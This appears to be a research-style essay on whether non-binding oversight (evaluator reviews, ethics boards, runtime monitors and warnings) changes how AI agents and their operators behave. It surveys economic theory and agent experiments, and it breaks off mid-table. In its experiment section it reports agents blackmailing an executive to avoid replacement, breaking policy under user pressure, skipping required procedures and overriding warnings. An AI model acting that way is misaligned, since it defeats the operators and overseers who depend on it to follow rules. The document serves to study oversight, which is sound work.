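# Does non-binding oversight advice change what AI agents and their operators do?

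## What non-binding oversight is and how its effect can be measured

Non-binding oversight is review by a party that may inspect, warn, recommend or publish but cannot require or block an action. In AI, the reviewers include outside evaluators who test models, ethics boards that advise company management, and software monitors that send warnings while a system is working. They review AI agents, which are AI models that use tools to take a series of actions toward completing a task, and operators, which are the people and organizations that develop, deploy or run AI systems. It is hard to tell from the public record whether their advice changes what agents and operators do, because an operator can welcome a recommendation, publish a reply and carry on as before.

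Much of the oversight of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) is non-binding. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) lists safety frameworks, voluntary commitments, external testing and transparency reports as the ways companies take responsibility for safety. The European Union, South Korea and California have also passed laws, but according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), it was too early to assess in detail how these would affect companies' practices or actual risks.

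Several decisions in 2026 made the question more pressing. In February Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, replaced hard commitments in its safety policy with "nonbinding but publicly-declared" goals (The Greek Courier, 2026). In September top tech firms signed a White House accord, a set of voluntary steps that may later become law (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). In October Anthropic began to let staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, see much of what Anthropic's own employees can see. METR will publish the results of its risk assessments, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The EU postponed the duties that its AI Act places on high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt,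 *Regulating AI Agents*, 2026).

### Degrees of force

Advice given only to the operator has the least formal force. In 2025 Anthropic shared drafts of a risk report with METR, which then obtained further non-public evidence in writing and in conversation. According to METR (2025), these exchanges led to several revisions of both the report and METR's review of it. Outsiders can learn only what the two parties choose to disclose about such private advice.

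Published advice can be read by people outside the company it addresses. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development. In a review published in May, METR (2026) found the report's evidence inadequate to establish this and recommended improvements. METR wrote that it expected the company to revise the public text, but it had no authority to require a revision. Some publications fall between private and public advice. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post. Readers of such a post cannot tell whether anything was left out or changed to get approval.

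Under a duty to reply, the addressee must answer the advice but may refuse to follow it. The clearest model comes from coroners in England and Wales, who must write to any person or body that they believe could act to prevent future deaths. The recipient must answer in writing within 56 days, and in most cases the Chief Coroner publishes both letters, according to the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Reports to Prevent Future Deaths (PFD reports)*. Technology companies receive these reports too. Gritt's *Leo Barber* (2025), for example, went to Google UK & Ireland. An AI equivalent would oblige a developer to answer an evaluator's findings by a fixed date. The procedure would be easy to adopt, but AI evaluators might lack the coroner's statutory standing, since they mostly work by agreement with the company they evaluate.

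Comply-or-explain requires more than a reply, because the addressee must either follow the recommendation or state publicly why it has not. The coroner's report to Google partly resembles this. In the text reproduced by InquestIQ (2025), Google's reply must set out the action taken or proposed, with a timetable, or explain why no action is proposed. Among AI developers, Anthropic's goals of February 2026 come close to a self-imposed version, because the company has said that it will grade its own progress on them. But Anthropic also wrote the goals, so it can choose what it will have to explain.

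An audit trigger is a condition, set in advance, that requires a review, a report or a stop once it is met. Many developers' safety frameworks contain such "if-then commitments". For example, if tests show that a model could meaningfully help novices make biological or chemical weapons, the developer must add security measures and monitoring. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers announced in 2025 that a new model had set off an early warning or that they could not rule out its having crossed a threshold, and they applied heightened safeguards as a precaution. But a company that writes its own trigger can usually rewrite it. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz makes this point in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* about Anthropic's 2026 policy, which the company can change at any time.

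The last degree is a veto, the power to stop an action or a release regardless of the operator's wishes. Nvidia's framework moves from documentation to something like a veto as risk rises. For models with the two lowest risk scores, engineers document their evaluation results. At the third score, someone must also review that documentation periodically. At the fourth, a business unit leader must approve a detailed risk assessment. At the fifth, approval must come from an independent committee, such as Nvidia's AI ethics committee.

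An oversight board's influence does not depend only on its formal power. In *How to design an AI ethics board* (2023), Schuett, Reuel and Carlier note that a company can bind itself by contract to an outside board's decisions, as Meta has done with its Oversight Board. The worst legal consequence of defying such a board, however, is liability for breach of contract. They think legally binding decisions would be very difficult, if not impossible, to arrange for a board inside the company. A board with no formal power can still publish its view or threaten to resign, and employees can threaten to leave. Schuett and colleagues still expect binding boards to be more effective, but they base this on reasoning and offer no measurement to support it.

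### Three addressees

Advice can go to the AI agent itself, as a line in its instructions or a message from a monitor during a task. The effect of such advice is easier to measure because researchers can run the same agent many times with the message and many times without it. Less careful comparisons can mislead, as in a pair of trials described by Gardhouse and colleagues. Anthropic had Claude run a small office vending machine, and the agent lost money by selling metal cubes below cost and giving steep discounts to employees who asked. Months later, Anthropic repeated the trial with improved models and better oversight tools, including a second AI agent in the role of "CEO". Results in its own offices improved substantially, though the same system lost more than $1,000 at the headquarters of the Wall Street Journal. Because Anthropic changed the models and the oversight together, the trials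 don't show how much the second agent contributed to the improvement.

A person who supervises an agent receives alerts and decides whether the agent may proceed. Letting the agent proceed despite a warning is an override. CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities* names automation bias, the habit of trusting AI output without enough scrutiny, as one concern. A supervisor with this habit may approve an agent's plan despite a warning, or obey a false alarm if it comes from another AI system.

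Reviews like METR's are addressed to the organization that builds or deploys the system. The organization weighs each review against cost and schedule, usually through several people with different interests, and it does so only once. Researchers cannot rerun Anthropic's spring of 2026 without METR's involvement. The evidence on organizations is therefore much weaker than the evidence on agents, and one cannot substitute for the other, since an agent's obedience to every reminder in its instructions does not show whether its developer heeds an evaluator.

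### Four outcomes

An addressee acknowledges advice by confirming that it has received and considered the advice. It accepts the advice by saying that it agrees or has done what the adviser recommended. Practice changes when the addressee actually does something differently, and harm falls when fewer or less serious injuries, losses or failures follow. In public discussion, people often treat evidence of one of these steps as evidence of the next.

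METR's review of the research-automation argument illustrates the difference between accepting advice, changing practice and reducing harm. METR found that Anthropic's summary of an internal survey on model use had counted one missing response as a negative one. It also recommended that the company change the framing of such surveys, enlarge the sample and offer finer answer options. Correcting the count in the report would show that Anthropic accepted the criticism, while running the next survey with a larger sample would be a change of practice. Any effect on harm would be a further step, and nearly impossible to detect in this case, because METR criticized Anthropic's argument but agreed that the risk was very low, based on other evidence that included its own evaluations.

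Revised documents are the easiest change for an outsider to observe. METR (2026) reviewed two versions of Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6, dated February 11 and March 3. Comparing them can show what the company rewrote, but not whether its engineers worked differently afterwards. An operator may adopt the form of the advice without changing its practice, which is called ritual compliance. In principle, a company may also reject a criticism in public and quietly act on it. And an operator may change its practice exactly as advised without reducing harm, because the advice was bad. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says there is too little evidence on how far AI companies keep their voluntary commitments or build their frameworks into wider practice.

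### Why an acceptance rate is not an effect

The acceptance rate is the share of recommendations that the recipient says it accepts or has carried out. It is simple to compute but easy to misread as a measure of the advice's effect. Suppose a reviewer makes 100 recommendations and the operator accepts 75, 60 of which it had already planned to carry out. The acceptance rate is 75 percent, but the advice caused at most 15 of the 75 changes.

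Put generally, the effect of a set of recommendations is the share of the changes that the operator makes with the advice, minus the share that it would have made without it:

effect = 0.75 − 0.60 = 0.15

The first number comes from the operator's records. The second describes something that did not happen, so a researcher has to estimate it, for instance from similar operators who received no advice.

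The first reviewer's advice caused at most 15 changes. The operator may have accepted some of the 15 recommendations without carrying them out, and others may have been prompted by something else, such as an accident, a customer's complaint or the expectation of a new law. If the operator never carried out five of them, and an accident would have forced another four, six remain. If a second reviewer's operator accepts only 30 recommendations out of 100 but had planned none of them, the acceptance rate is less than half as high, but the second reviewer may have caused up to 30 changes, twice the first reviewer's maximum.

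This calculation can understate the effect of oversight. An operator that expects a review may fix faults before the reviewer arrives, and those fixes are then counted among the 60 changes "already planned". The figure of 15 therefore measures the effect of the recommendations, not the whole effect of having a reviewer. Measuring the whole effect would require comparing operators that expect a review with operators that do not.

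### Two selection problems

Advisers may recommend only what they expect the recipient to accept. In the example above, the operator refused 25 recommendations. If the reviewer had foreseen 20 of these refusals and left those items out, the operator would have accepted 75 out of 80, raising the acceptance rate from 75 to 94 percent without any change in the operator's conduct. A high acceptance rate may therefore reflect the reviewer's caution as much as the operator's willingness. AI evaluators have some reason to be tactful, because they often depend on the company for access. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes outside testing as something the company invites. This does not show that any particular evaluator has softened its advice, and METR's May review of Anthropic was quite critical.

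Ignored warnings become known mainly after disasters, while a warning that prevented an accident may leave no public trace. In September 2026 British Columbia sued OpenAI over the school shooting at Tumbler Ridge. The province alleges that the company had flagged the shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025 and chose not to tell the police. Sharma (2026), in *B.C. sues OpenAI*, stresses that every claim in the case is untested. Even if a court accepted them all, the case could not show how often the company acted on such flags, or how often it took no action and nothing followed. If an operator heeds 150 of 200 warnings, and two of the 50 it ignores precede a disaster, investigators will find only those two, and a reader of their reports might conclude that the operator never listens.

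### What each kind of evidence can show

Research on advice without authority uses several kinds of evidence, much of it from outside AI. These differ in which of the four outcomes they measure and in how well they account for what would have happened without the advice.

| Kind of evidence | What it can show | What it cannot show alone |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | The conditions under which advice should move a decision-maker | Whether real agents and operators meet those conditions |
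| Experiments on AI agents | The causal effect of a warning on conduct in a test task | Conduct in real deployments; anything about the agent's operator |
| Experiments on people | The causal effect of an alert on a supervisor's decision | Whether the effect lasts under daily workload |
| Natural experiments | The effect of advice where chance or a narrow vote decides who receives it | Whether the result holds for AI companies |
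| Comply-or-explain records | How many companies follow a code, and what reasons the others give | Whether practice matches the statement |
| Scoring of voluntary pledges | Which promises have public evidence behind them | Whether the pledge caused the conduct |
| Tracked recommendations | Acceptance and, with follow-up, implementation | Which changes the addressee had already planned |
| Case reports | How a particular piece of advice succeeded or failed | How common that course of events is |
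| Investigations after failures | Who received which warning, and when | How many warnings people heeded |

Comparisons between advice and vetoes need the same care. A company that lets a committee block its releases probably differs in other ways from one that only takes advice, and may well have been more cautious before the committee existed. A better safety record at the company with the veto would not by itself show that the veto caused it.

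## Theories of when advice without authority moves a decision-maker

An operator that is free to ignore advice needs some reason to follow it. Economists have mostly looked for that reason in what the adviser knows, while scholars of regulation have mostly looked at what may happen to an operator that refuses. Sociologists have tried to explain why organizations sometimes adopt recommended procedures but go on working as before. Nearly all of this theory concerns company boards, shareholders and government agencies, so its assumptions need checking before anyone applies it to AI.

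### Cheap talk

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) sets out the standard model. An adviser knows something that a decision-maker does not and sends a message about it, and the decision-maker then does as it likes. Economists call such a message "cheap talk" because sending it does not in itself make the adviser worse off and the decision-maker cannot check it. The two parties want somewhat different things, and both know how large the difference is.

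Malenko (2023), in *Information Flows, Organizational Structure, and Corporate Governance*, sets out a simple version. The unknown fact is a number θ, equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The decision-maker chooses an action *a* and suffers a loss of (*a* − θ)², so its best action is θ. The adviser's loss is (*a* − θ − *b*)², so the adviser prefers the action θ + *b*, where *b* is the conflict of interest. In AI oversight, θ might be the severity of a fault in a model and *a* the effort that the operator puts into safeguards. An evaluator with *b* = 0.1 wants slightly more effort than the operator does, whatever the severity.

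The operator cannot rely on exact severity reports. If the operator believed every number, an evaluator that found a severity of 0.5 would report 0.6 to get the effort it wanted. The operator would learn to subtract 0.1, and the evaluator would then have a reason to report 0.7.

A rougher message can work. Suppose the evaluator says only "low" or "high", depending on whether the severity is below or above a cutoff *c*. An operator that hears "low" knows only that the severity is between 0 and *c*, and chooses the middle, *c*/2. An operator that hears "high" chooses (1 + *c*)/2. For both messages to be honest, an evaluator that finds a severity of exactly *c* must be indifferent between them. Its preferred action, *c* + *b*, must therefore lie halfway between the two responses:

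*c* + *b* = ½ [*c*/2 + (1 + *c*)/2], which gives *c* = 1/2 − 2*b*

With *b* = 0.1 the cutoff is 0.3, and the operator responds with 0.15 to a report of "low" and 0.65 to a report of "high". An evaluator that finds a severity of 0.3 wants a response of 0.4, which is 0.25 away from each. A cutoff of 0.5 would fail because the responses would be 0.25 and 0.75, and an evaluator that found a severity of 0.45 would want 0.55, which is closer to 0.75, and so would say "high".

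A third grade does not fit. The same halfway condition applies at every cutoff and makes each interval longer than the one below it by 4*b*, here 0.4. Three intervals would have lengths of *x*, *x* + 0.4 and *x* + 0.8, which add up to more than the whole scale. Three grades fit when *b* falls to 0.05, and seven fit at 0.01. When *b* is 0.25 or more, the advice carries no information.

Advice grows coarser as interests diverge because the evaluator has reason to tell the truth only when the gaps between messages are large. The evaluator gains by exaggerating if the next message up would produce slightly more effort, but does better to tell the truth if it would produce far more effort than even the evaluator wants. A larger conflict of interest requires larger gaps, so fewer messages fit on the scale.

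Coarse advice can still help the operator a lot. Without any advice, the operator's expected loss is 1/12, or about 0.083, and the two-grade message cuts it to about 0.031. An operator with no advice would choose 0.5, so "low" shifts that choice by 0.35 and "high" by only 0.15. Reassurance from an evaluator known to be cautious should therefore change the operator's choice more than a warning does.

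A small conflict does not guarantee that advice works, either. Malenko notes that there is always another equilibrium, in which the adviser's messages mean nothing, the decision-maker ignores them, and neither has a reason to change. An adviser who expects this may also stop gathering information. The general pattern does not depend on the uniform scale or the squared losses, which Malenko uses for simplicity. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"*, found and repaired mistakes in the original proof that such equilibria exist, so the theorem stands.

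If the operator instead gave the evaluator binding power over the decision, the evaluator would choose θ + *b*. The operator's loss would be *b*², or 0.01 in the example, which is a third of its loss under advice. At *b* = 0.3, handing over the decision is worse for the operator than deciding with no information, with a loss of 0.09 compared with 0.083. Malenko reports the general result, which the economist Wouter Dessein proved in 2002: delegation is better than keeping control only when the conflict is small. A veto is weaker than full delegation because its holder can stop a release but cannot set the level of safeguards.

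Advice works differently when the decision is about timing, such as when to launch a product or close a bank branch. Malenko describes work with Grenadier and another co-author (2016) which found that communication is efficient when the adviser prefers to act later than the decision-maker does, because nobody can go back and act earlier. Once a cautious adviser says "now", the decision-maker has no reason to wait. Many AI evaluators are in the cautious adviser's position when they advise on a release date. But the result assumes that the operator values the evaluator's knowledge enough to wait for it, and an operator racing a competitor may not.

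The model also leaves out evidence that the decision-maker can check. Anthropic could check METR's point about the miscounted survey response against the survey itself, whatever METR's motives. Similarly, when an evaluator supplies test cases that an operator can rerun, its advice is more than cheap talk, and a conflict of interest should matter much less.

### Votes, petitions and several advisers

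Advice can fail to inform a decision-maker even when it comes from many advisers. In *Nonbinding Voting for Shareholder Proposals*, Levit and Malenko (2011) studied shareholder votes that management may disregard, and found that these votes generally fail to convey shareholders' views when the interests of shareholders and management differ.

A non-binding vote can fail to convey what shareholders know because each one considers how the others will vote. Suppose that 100 shareholders each hold a little private information about a proposal, and that a manager who dislikes it will give way only if at least 90 vote in favor. One shareholder's vote then matters only if exactly 89 others have voted yes. If those 89 voted on their own information, the case for the proposal must be very strong, and a shareholder with private doubts should set them aside and vote yes. Every shareholder can reason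 this way, so all of them vote yes whatever they know, and the manager ignores the count because it carries no information about the proposal. In a binding majority vote, a single vote matters when the others are about evenly split, so a shareholder's own information is still worth using.

Levit and Malenko's *Non-binding Voting for Shareholder Proposals* (2010), a summary of the same research, adds that advisory votes work better when an activist investor can discipline the manager, but only if the activist's interests conflict substantially with those of the other shareholders. The summary also reports that in some cases an advisory vote conveys more information than a binding one. Malenko's later survey explains that when such an activist is present, the vote becomes binding in effect once support reaches a level that depends on the company. Natural experiments can test whether real companies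 respond to advisory votes.

Petitions have a similar weakness. *Public Protests and Policy Making* (Battaglini, 2017) models citizens who signal what they know to a policymaker who is free to ignore it. According to *Informal Elections with Dispersed Information* (Ekmekci and Lauermann, 2024), the model implies that even a large number of informed people may fail to convey what they know if each knows little or their conflict of interest with the policymaker is too great.

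Ekmekci and Lauermann argue that this result depends on participation being free. In their model, people differ in how burdensome they find it to take part. Those who find it easy join whatever they know, and those who find it very burdensome stay at home. People in between join only if their information supports the cause, which makes turnout informative. A burden that would weaken a binding election by keeping voters away can therefore make an advisory one credible. Great enthusiasm can have the opposite effect, because turnout is less informative when people would have come whatever they knew. On this account, a resignation from an AI ethics board should influence management more than a signature on a letter, since the member gives something up by resigning.

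In their model, the conflict of interest determines whether information gets through when participation is free, but when participation is costly, the most important factor is how much evidence the decision-maker needs before it will change its plan.

In all of these models, the difficulty comes from differing interests. But an evaluator and an operator may want the same thing and disagree about the facts. Malenko describes a model by Kakhbod and colleagues (2022) in which shareholders and managers hold different beliefs, and each shareholder who speaks to management makes the others more persuasive because shared information narrows the disagreement. A second or third AI evaluator should therefore help a good deal if the operator doubts the risk, but much less if the operator understands the risk and prefers to take it.

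### Formal and real authority

An adviser with no power to decide can still determine the outcome. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. In the paper's model, a superior has the right to choose among several projects, and a subordinate recommends one. Each may or may not learn what the projects are worth. If the superior learns this, she chooses her own favorite. Otherwise, she approves whatever an informed subordinate proposes, because she might pick something worse by herself.

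Suppose the superior becomes informed with probability *E* and the subordinate with probability *e*. The subordinate's recommendation decides the outcome with probability (1 − *E*) × *e*. If *E* is 0.2 and *e* is 0.6, the subordinate in effect decides 48 percent of the time, the superior decides 20 percent of the time, and otherwise nothing happens. If extra duties cut the superior's chance of being informed to 0.05, the subordinate's share rises to 57 percent. It would rise further because a subordinate who expects to be overruled less often works harder to become informed. Urgency has a similar effect, because a superior with little time investigates less and approves more.

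An outside evaluator without authority can therefore still influence an operator if it knows more than the operator does. In frontier AI, the operator often knows more. METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's risk report, for example, relied partly on evidence that Anthropic supplied. An evaluator should have the most influence when it runs tests that the operator cannot or does not run. The access that Anthropic gave METR staff in 2026 could increase METR's influence without giving it any right to decide.

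The distinction between formal and real authority also weakens the case for vetoes. If a release committee depends on the engineers' own risk assessment, the committee has formal authority but the engineers have real authority. The same is true when a person must approve hundreds of an AI agent's actions in a day. But Aghion and Tirole identify one advantage that even an uninformed superior keeps. If some options would do harm and the subordinate can prove which ones, the superior can refuse to approve anything until she has seen the proof. An adviser can ask for such proof, but the operator may go ahead without providing it.

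Binding power can also reduce how much its holder is told. In the model, a subordinate whose aims differ widely from his superior's tells her less when she has the right to decide, because he fears she will use the information to overrule him. When their aims are close, her authority may lead him to tell her more. By this reasoning, a developer might show an evaluator more if the evaluator could not block a release. This is probably the best theoretical argument for leaving some oversight advisory.

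Counts of overrides, like acceptance rates, can mislead because advisers censor themselves. Aghion and Tirole point out that people do not propose their preferred project when they know it will fail.

### Reputation and the threat of binding rules

An operator may follow advice that it thinks is wrong, because refusing would be expensive. Let *c* be the cost of following the advice, *g* the benefit that the operator itself expects from it, and *r* the damage to its reputation if it refuses. Let *p* be the amount by which a refusal raises the probability of a binding rule, and *L* what that rule would cost. The operator should follow the advice if

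*g* + *r* + *pL* > *c*

Suppose following the advice would cost an operator $10 million, the operator expects $2 million of benefit from it, and refusing would do $3 million of damage to its reputation. If a binding rule would cost the operator $100 million, the threat of that rule is enough to make it follow the advice when refusing raises the probability of the rule by more than five percentage points. If a law is certain to pass or certain not to, the operator has no reason to follow advice to prevent it, because refusing doesn't change the probability. A law that is certain to pass may still give the operator a reason to prepare.

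Threats against a whole industry are weaker for this reason. If ten such companies each add one percentage point to the probability by refusing, each saves $10 million and loses only $6 million through forgone benefit, lost reputation and added risk. All ten therefore refuse, which raises the probability by ten points and costs each company an expected $10 million. They would all have done better to comply. An industry body that can monitor and discipline its members may solve this problem, but separate pledges do not.

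Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite made the threat part of a general method in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). They drew enforcement as a pyramid. At the base the regulator persuades, and most cases end there. If persuasion fails, the regulator moves up to a warning letter, then to civil and criminal penalties, and finally to suspending or revoking the company's license. When the company cooperates, the regulator moves back down. Persuasion works at the base because both sides know about the upper levels. An AI evaluator that can only publish has no upper levels of its own, so whether its advice works depends on whether somebody else, such as a legislature or a large customer, can impose consequences.

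The "shadow of hierarchy" is political scientists' term for a government's power to intervene. Heritier and Eckert (2008) asked whether industry self-regulation in European environmental policy depends on that power. They note that governments turn to industry in technically complex areas because industry has more expertise. But a government that lacks the expertise to regulate may struggle to convince anyone that it will, which weakens the threat of intervention. Companies also have their own reasons to adopt common standards, such as making their products work together, so the existence of self-regulation does not prove that a threat produced it.

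A threat can make advice less effective. Malenko describes work by Levit on a shareholder who advises a manager and can start a public campaign if the manager refuses the advice. The manager listens more closely when a campaign would hurt him badly. But if it would hurt the shareholder much more than the manager, the manager acts with more bias than he would without any threat, and communication gets worse. In Levit's analysis, a shareholder who could sell but stays to fight shows confidence in his proposal, though the manager may also expect him to give up because he can sell. Members of an AI ethics board who can resign are in much the same position.

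Publicity puts pressure on advisers as well as on the people they advise. Malenko cites a study by Hao and colleagues (2023) of company directors, some of whose votes became public. More than 99 percent of the publicly disclosed proposals passed, compared with 44 percent of the undisclosed ones. The two groups may have contained different sorts of proposals, so publicity may not explain the whole gap. Boards were also more likely to modify management's proposals in discussion before a vote that would be disclosed. This fits a theory that directors conform in public and make up for it by arguing harder in private. If AI evaluators behave the same way, a mild published review may follow a severe private one.

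When a decision-maker follows advice under threat, it is also unclear whether the advice persuaded them. Malenko points out that if activists succeed more often when they can credibly intervene, managers may have learned more from them, but other explanations involve no learning. For example, a manager may simply give in. The difference matters for oversight because an operator that gave in without being persuaded has reason to return to its old practice once the pressure stops.

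### Compliance as ritual

The theories so far treat following advice as a single act, but sociologists distinguish adopting a formal structure from changing the work. In 1977 John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organizations adopt many formal structures because the people around them consider these proper. A school or company without the expected department or plan looks irresponsible and may lose support. But the structure often gets in the way, so the organization separates its daily work from the structure and discourages close inspection. Meyer and Rowan called this decoupling. It does not require bad faith, since managers may believe that the new structure works.

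Michael Power argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that auditors can rarely examine an organization's work in detail, so they examine its system for controlling that work. The organization responds by building systems that are easy to audit. A clean report then reassures everyone, although the auditor has mostly confirmed that records exist and agree with one another. An evaluator that reviews an AI company's risk report without testing the company's models could give the same unwarranted reassurance.

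Lauren Edelman studied how American employers responded to civil rights law. The statutes prohibited discrimination but gave little detail about what employers had to do, and many employers created equal-opportunity offices and grievance procedures to show good faith. Edelman later argued that judges came to accept these structures as evidence of fair treatment without asking whether they worked. Organizations thus helped define what the law required of them. Voluntary AI safety frameworks could also shape the law if lawmakers model legal duties on what companies already publish. Edelman also acknowledged that a symbolic office can gain influence, because its staff may take its stated purpose seriously and press for it.

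Ritual compliance complicates the theory of threats. If a regulator can see only documents, a stronger threat gives the operator more reason to produce documents, but the operator's practice will probably change only if somebody can inspect it.

### Predictions about operators

These explanations can all be partly true, but they lead to different expectations about where advice will work.

| Explanation | Advice should change practice when | A finding that would count against it |
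|---|---|---|
| Cheap talk | The adviser and the operator want nearly the same thing | Operators act on uncheckable advice from advisers with sharply opposed interests, without outside pressure |
| Real authority | The adviser knows more than the operator, or the operator is short of time | Well-informed operators with time to investigate follow advice just as often |
| Reputation | Outsiders can see the advice and the response | Operators follow private advice as often as published advice |
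| Threat of binding rules | Refusing makes a binding rule more likely | Operators keep following the advice after the threat has gone |
| Ritual | Someone inspects the work as well as the documents | Practice changes as much as documents do, even where nobody checks |

The most useful cases for comparing these theories are those in which only one condition changes. If a government drops a planned law while evaluators keep giving the same advice, the theory of threats predicts that operators will follow the advice less, while the theories based on information predict little change. If an adviser starts to publish what it used to say in private, the reputation and ritual theories both predict that operators will accept its advice more often, so only evidence of whether operators change their practice can separate the two.

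### Where AI agents fit poorly

Most of these assumptions describe an organization or a person with lasting interests. An AI agent has no career, and in many deployments it begins each task with no memory of the last one, so it has no reputation of its own to protect. Its developer does have a reputation, and a fine or a new law also falls on the developer. Developers can retrain an agent or shut it down, but whether that prospect affects the agent's behavior during a task needs to be tested.

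The cheap-talk model also requires a decision-maker that has stable aims and considers the adviser's motives. An AI agent's aims come from its training and instructions, and can vary with the wording of a prompt. Developers train agents to follow instructions, so an agent may treat advice as an order. All of these theories depend on a distinction between advice and commands that may hardly exist for the agent. An agent may also acknowledge a warning and then go ahead anyway, which looks like ritual compliance, but it need not be seeking approval, the usual motive for decoupling.

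Aghion and Tirole's account fits best where the AI agent is the subordinate and a busy person approves its work. Where the agent receives the advice, the information-based theories still predict that reminding it of a rule already in its instructions will have no effect, because the reminder adds no information. If such a reminder does change what the agent does, the cause must be something these theories leave out, such as where the agent's attention falls or how strongly it responds to a repeated instruction.

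## Experiments that remind, warn or block AI agents

Researchers can test whether reminding an agent of a rule it already has changes what it does by keeping the task the same and varying the force of the oversight. The weakest form is a rule in the agent's instructions. Stronger forms are a reminder just before a likely mistake, a warning the agent can override, and a block it cannot override. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 cover all four forms, though no single study compares them all.

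### Rules in the instructions

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured how often customer-service agents followed rules that nothing enforced. The agents handled 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks, with another AI model playing the customer. Their instructions included the company's policy, which required them, for example, to confirm a customer's identity before looking up an order. Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the whole policy in 93 percent of the retail tasks and 70 percent of the airline tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5 did so in 92 and 71 percent, and Qwen3-32B, a smaller model that anyone can download, in 38 and 35 percent.

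The agents broke the rules more often when the customer pushed them to. Kamath and colleagues wrote 17 retail tasks in which the customer wanted something the policy forbade. Sonnet 4.5 kept to the policy in 24 percent of these tasks and completed the forbidden action in 29 percent. GPT-5 kept to the policy in 71 percent and completed the forbidden action in 4 percent. The exact rates are uncertain because there were only 17 tasks, but the drop for Sonnet 4.5 is too large to be due to chance.

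Firmer wording helps only modestly. Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, asked agents to find where a function or class was defined in one of 16 collections of Python code. The default instructions told the agent to read the code and not to rely on memory. A stricter version let it name only files and functions that it had opened during the session, and told it to answer "I don't know" if it had not found the answer there. An automatic check then tested whether the agent had read everything it named. With the stricter instructions, the share of answers that passed rose from zero to 3.7 percent for the large model Qwen3.5-397B. For Google's Gemma-4-31B, it rose from 1.6 to 13.1 percent, mostly because the model declined to answer more often.

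The check was crude. It searched the answers for names and passed any answer that contained none. But an AI judge that read the same records was even stricter. Qwen3.5-397B also had little need to obey, because it got about half of its answers right without reading the relevant code. Elkoussy and Perez think that models take this shortcut when following the procedure becomes burdensome, and their agents did answer from memory less often when the code was little known.

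Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (June 2025) tested whether instructions restrain agents that have a much stronger incentive to break them. The researchers placed models in a fictional company, where the agent read emails revealing that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Many models, including Anthropic's own, resorted to blackmail. Explicit instructions not to endanger people and not to use personal affairs as leverage made blackmail less common but did not eliminate it. The experiment shows that an agent can do what its instructions clearly forbid. Its rates do not measure how often agents misbehave in ordinary work, because the researchers deliberately left the agent few other ways to protect its goal.

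### Reminders before a likely mistake

Agents also broke some rules when they were given all of them at every step and told to follow them. Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026) found this in *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, which tested agents in three simulated environments. The tasks were to deliver packages by truck, cook a meal and mix paints to get a target color. Many of the rules concerned order, such as delivering one package before another.

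Alamdari and colleagues then added a monitor that tried to predict violations. At each step it generated several possible continuations of the agent's work and used them to estimate the chance that the agent would break a rule within the next three steps. If the estimate passed a threshold, the monitor intervened in one of three ways:

- It added a reminder to the agent's prompt, naming the rule at risk and telling the agent to double-check its response.
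- It had the agent produce five candidate actions and chose the one with the fewest predicted violations.
- It handed the step to a substitute, which was the same model with instructions to follow the rules but none to complete the task.

Only the reminder is advice, because the other two methods take the choice away from the agent. The tests used 40 runs for each method. In every combination of model and environment, at least one method lowered the violation rate, and the agents did their tasks about as well as before. The size of the improvement varied widely, and Alamdari and colleagues do not name a best method, so their results do not establish that taking the choice away works better than a well-timed reminder.

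It is hard to say why such a reminder would work when the agent already has the rule. The reminder was about one rule from a list, came when a violation was near, and opened with a demand for attention in capital letters. It also gave the agent new information about which rule it was about to break, which can explain part of the effect. Equally emphatic reminders about randomly chosen rules would help separate these explanations, but the experiment did not include them.

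A reminder also depends on a monitor detecting the problem. In a separate test, Alamdari and colleagues asked AI models whether one event had followed another in a long record. Smaller models began to make mistakes when about ten steps separated the two events. The strongest models answered this simple question well but were less accurate on more complicated patterns. Monitoring worked better when an AI model only labeled each event and a logic program tracked the order. In this setup, even small models detected violations more reliably than large models that judged the whole record alone. Monitor accuracy is especially important because agents can also follow bad advice.

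### Warnings that an agent can override

Elkoussy and Perez varied the force of oversight more directly. They gave seven models twelve kinds of task, such as processing every item in a list or repeating a step until a total reached a target. Each kind had five levels of difficulty, and a correct solution took between 2 and 50 tool calls, which are requests to run a program. The programs did simple arithmetic and had uninformative names like "tool_a", so agents had to follow the procedure and could not rely on general knowledge. Each model completed 360 runs in each of three settings.

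In the baseline setting, nobody intervened, and software scored the run afterwards. In the "block-and-warn" setting, the software checked every call before running it. It held back any call that broke a rule and warned the agent, but let the call through if the agent repeated it as its next call. In the "soft-block" setting, the agent could also correct itself after a blocked call, but the run ended after three violations of the same rule.

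Block-and-warn is non-binding, since an agent can override any warning by repeating the action. It is still more forceful than a message, because the agent has to attempt the action twice to carry it out.

Elkoussy and Perez scored compliance by weighting each rule by its importance:

compliance = 1 − (weight of the broken rules ÷ weight of all the rules)

A run that breaks rules carrying a quarter of the total weight scores 0.75 for compliance. Rules about the order and number of calls make up about 73 percent of the weight. Accuracy is the share of runs that end with the correct number. The table gives compliance first and accuracy second.

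| Model | No intervention | Block-and-warn | Soft-block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.91 / 98.9% | 0.90 / 84.2% | 0.94 / 91.1% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.87 / 43.3% | 0.83 / 40.3% | 0.80 / 41.9% |
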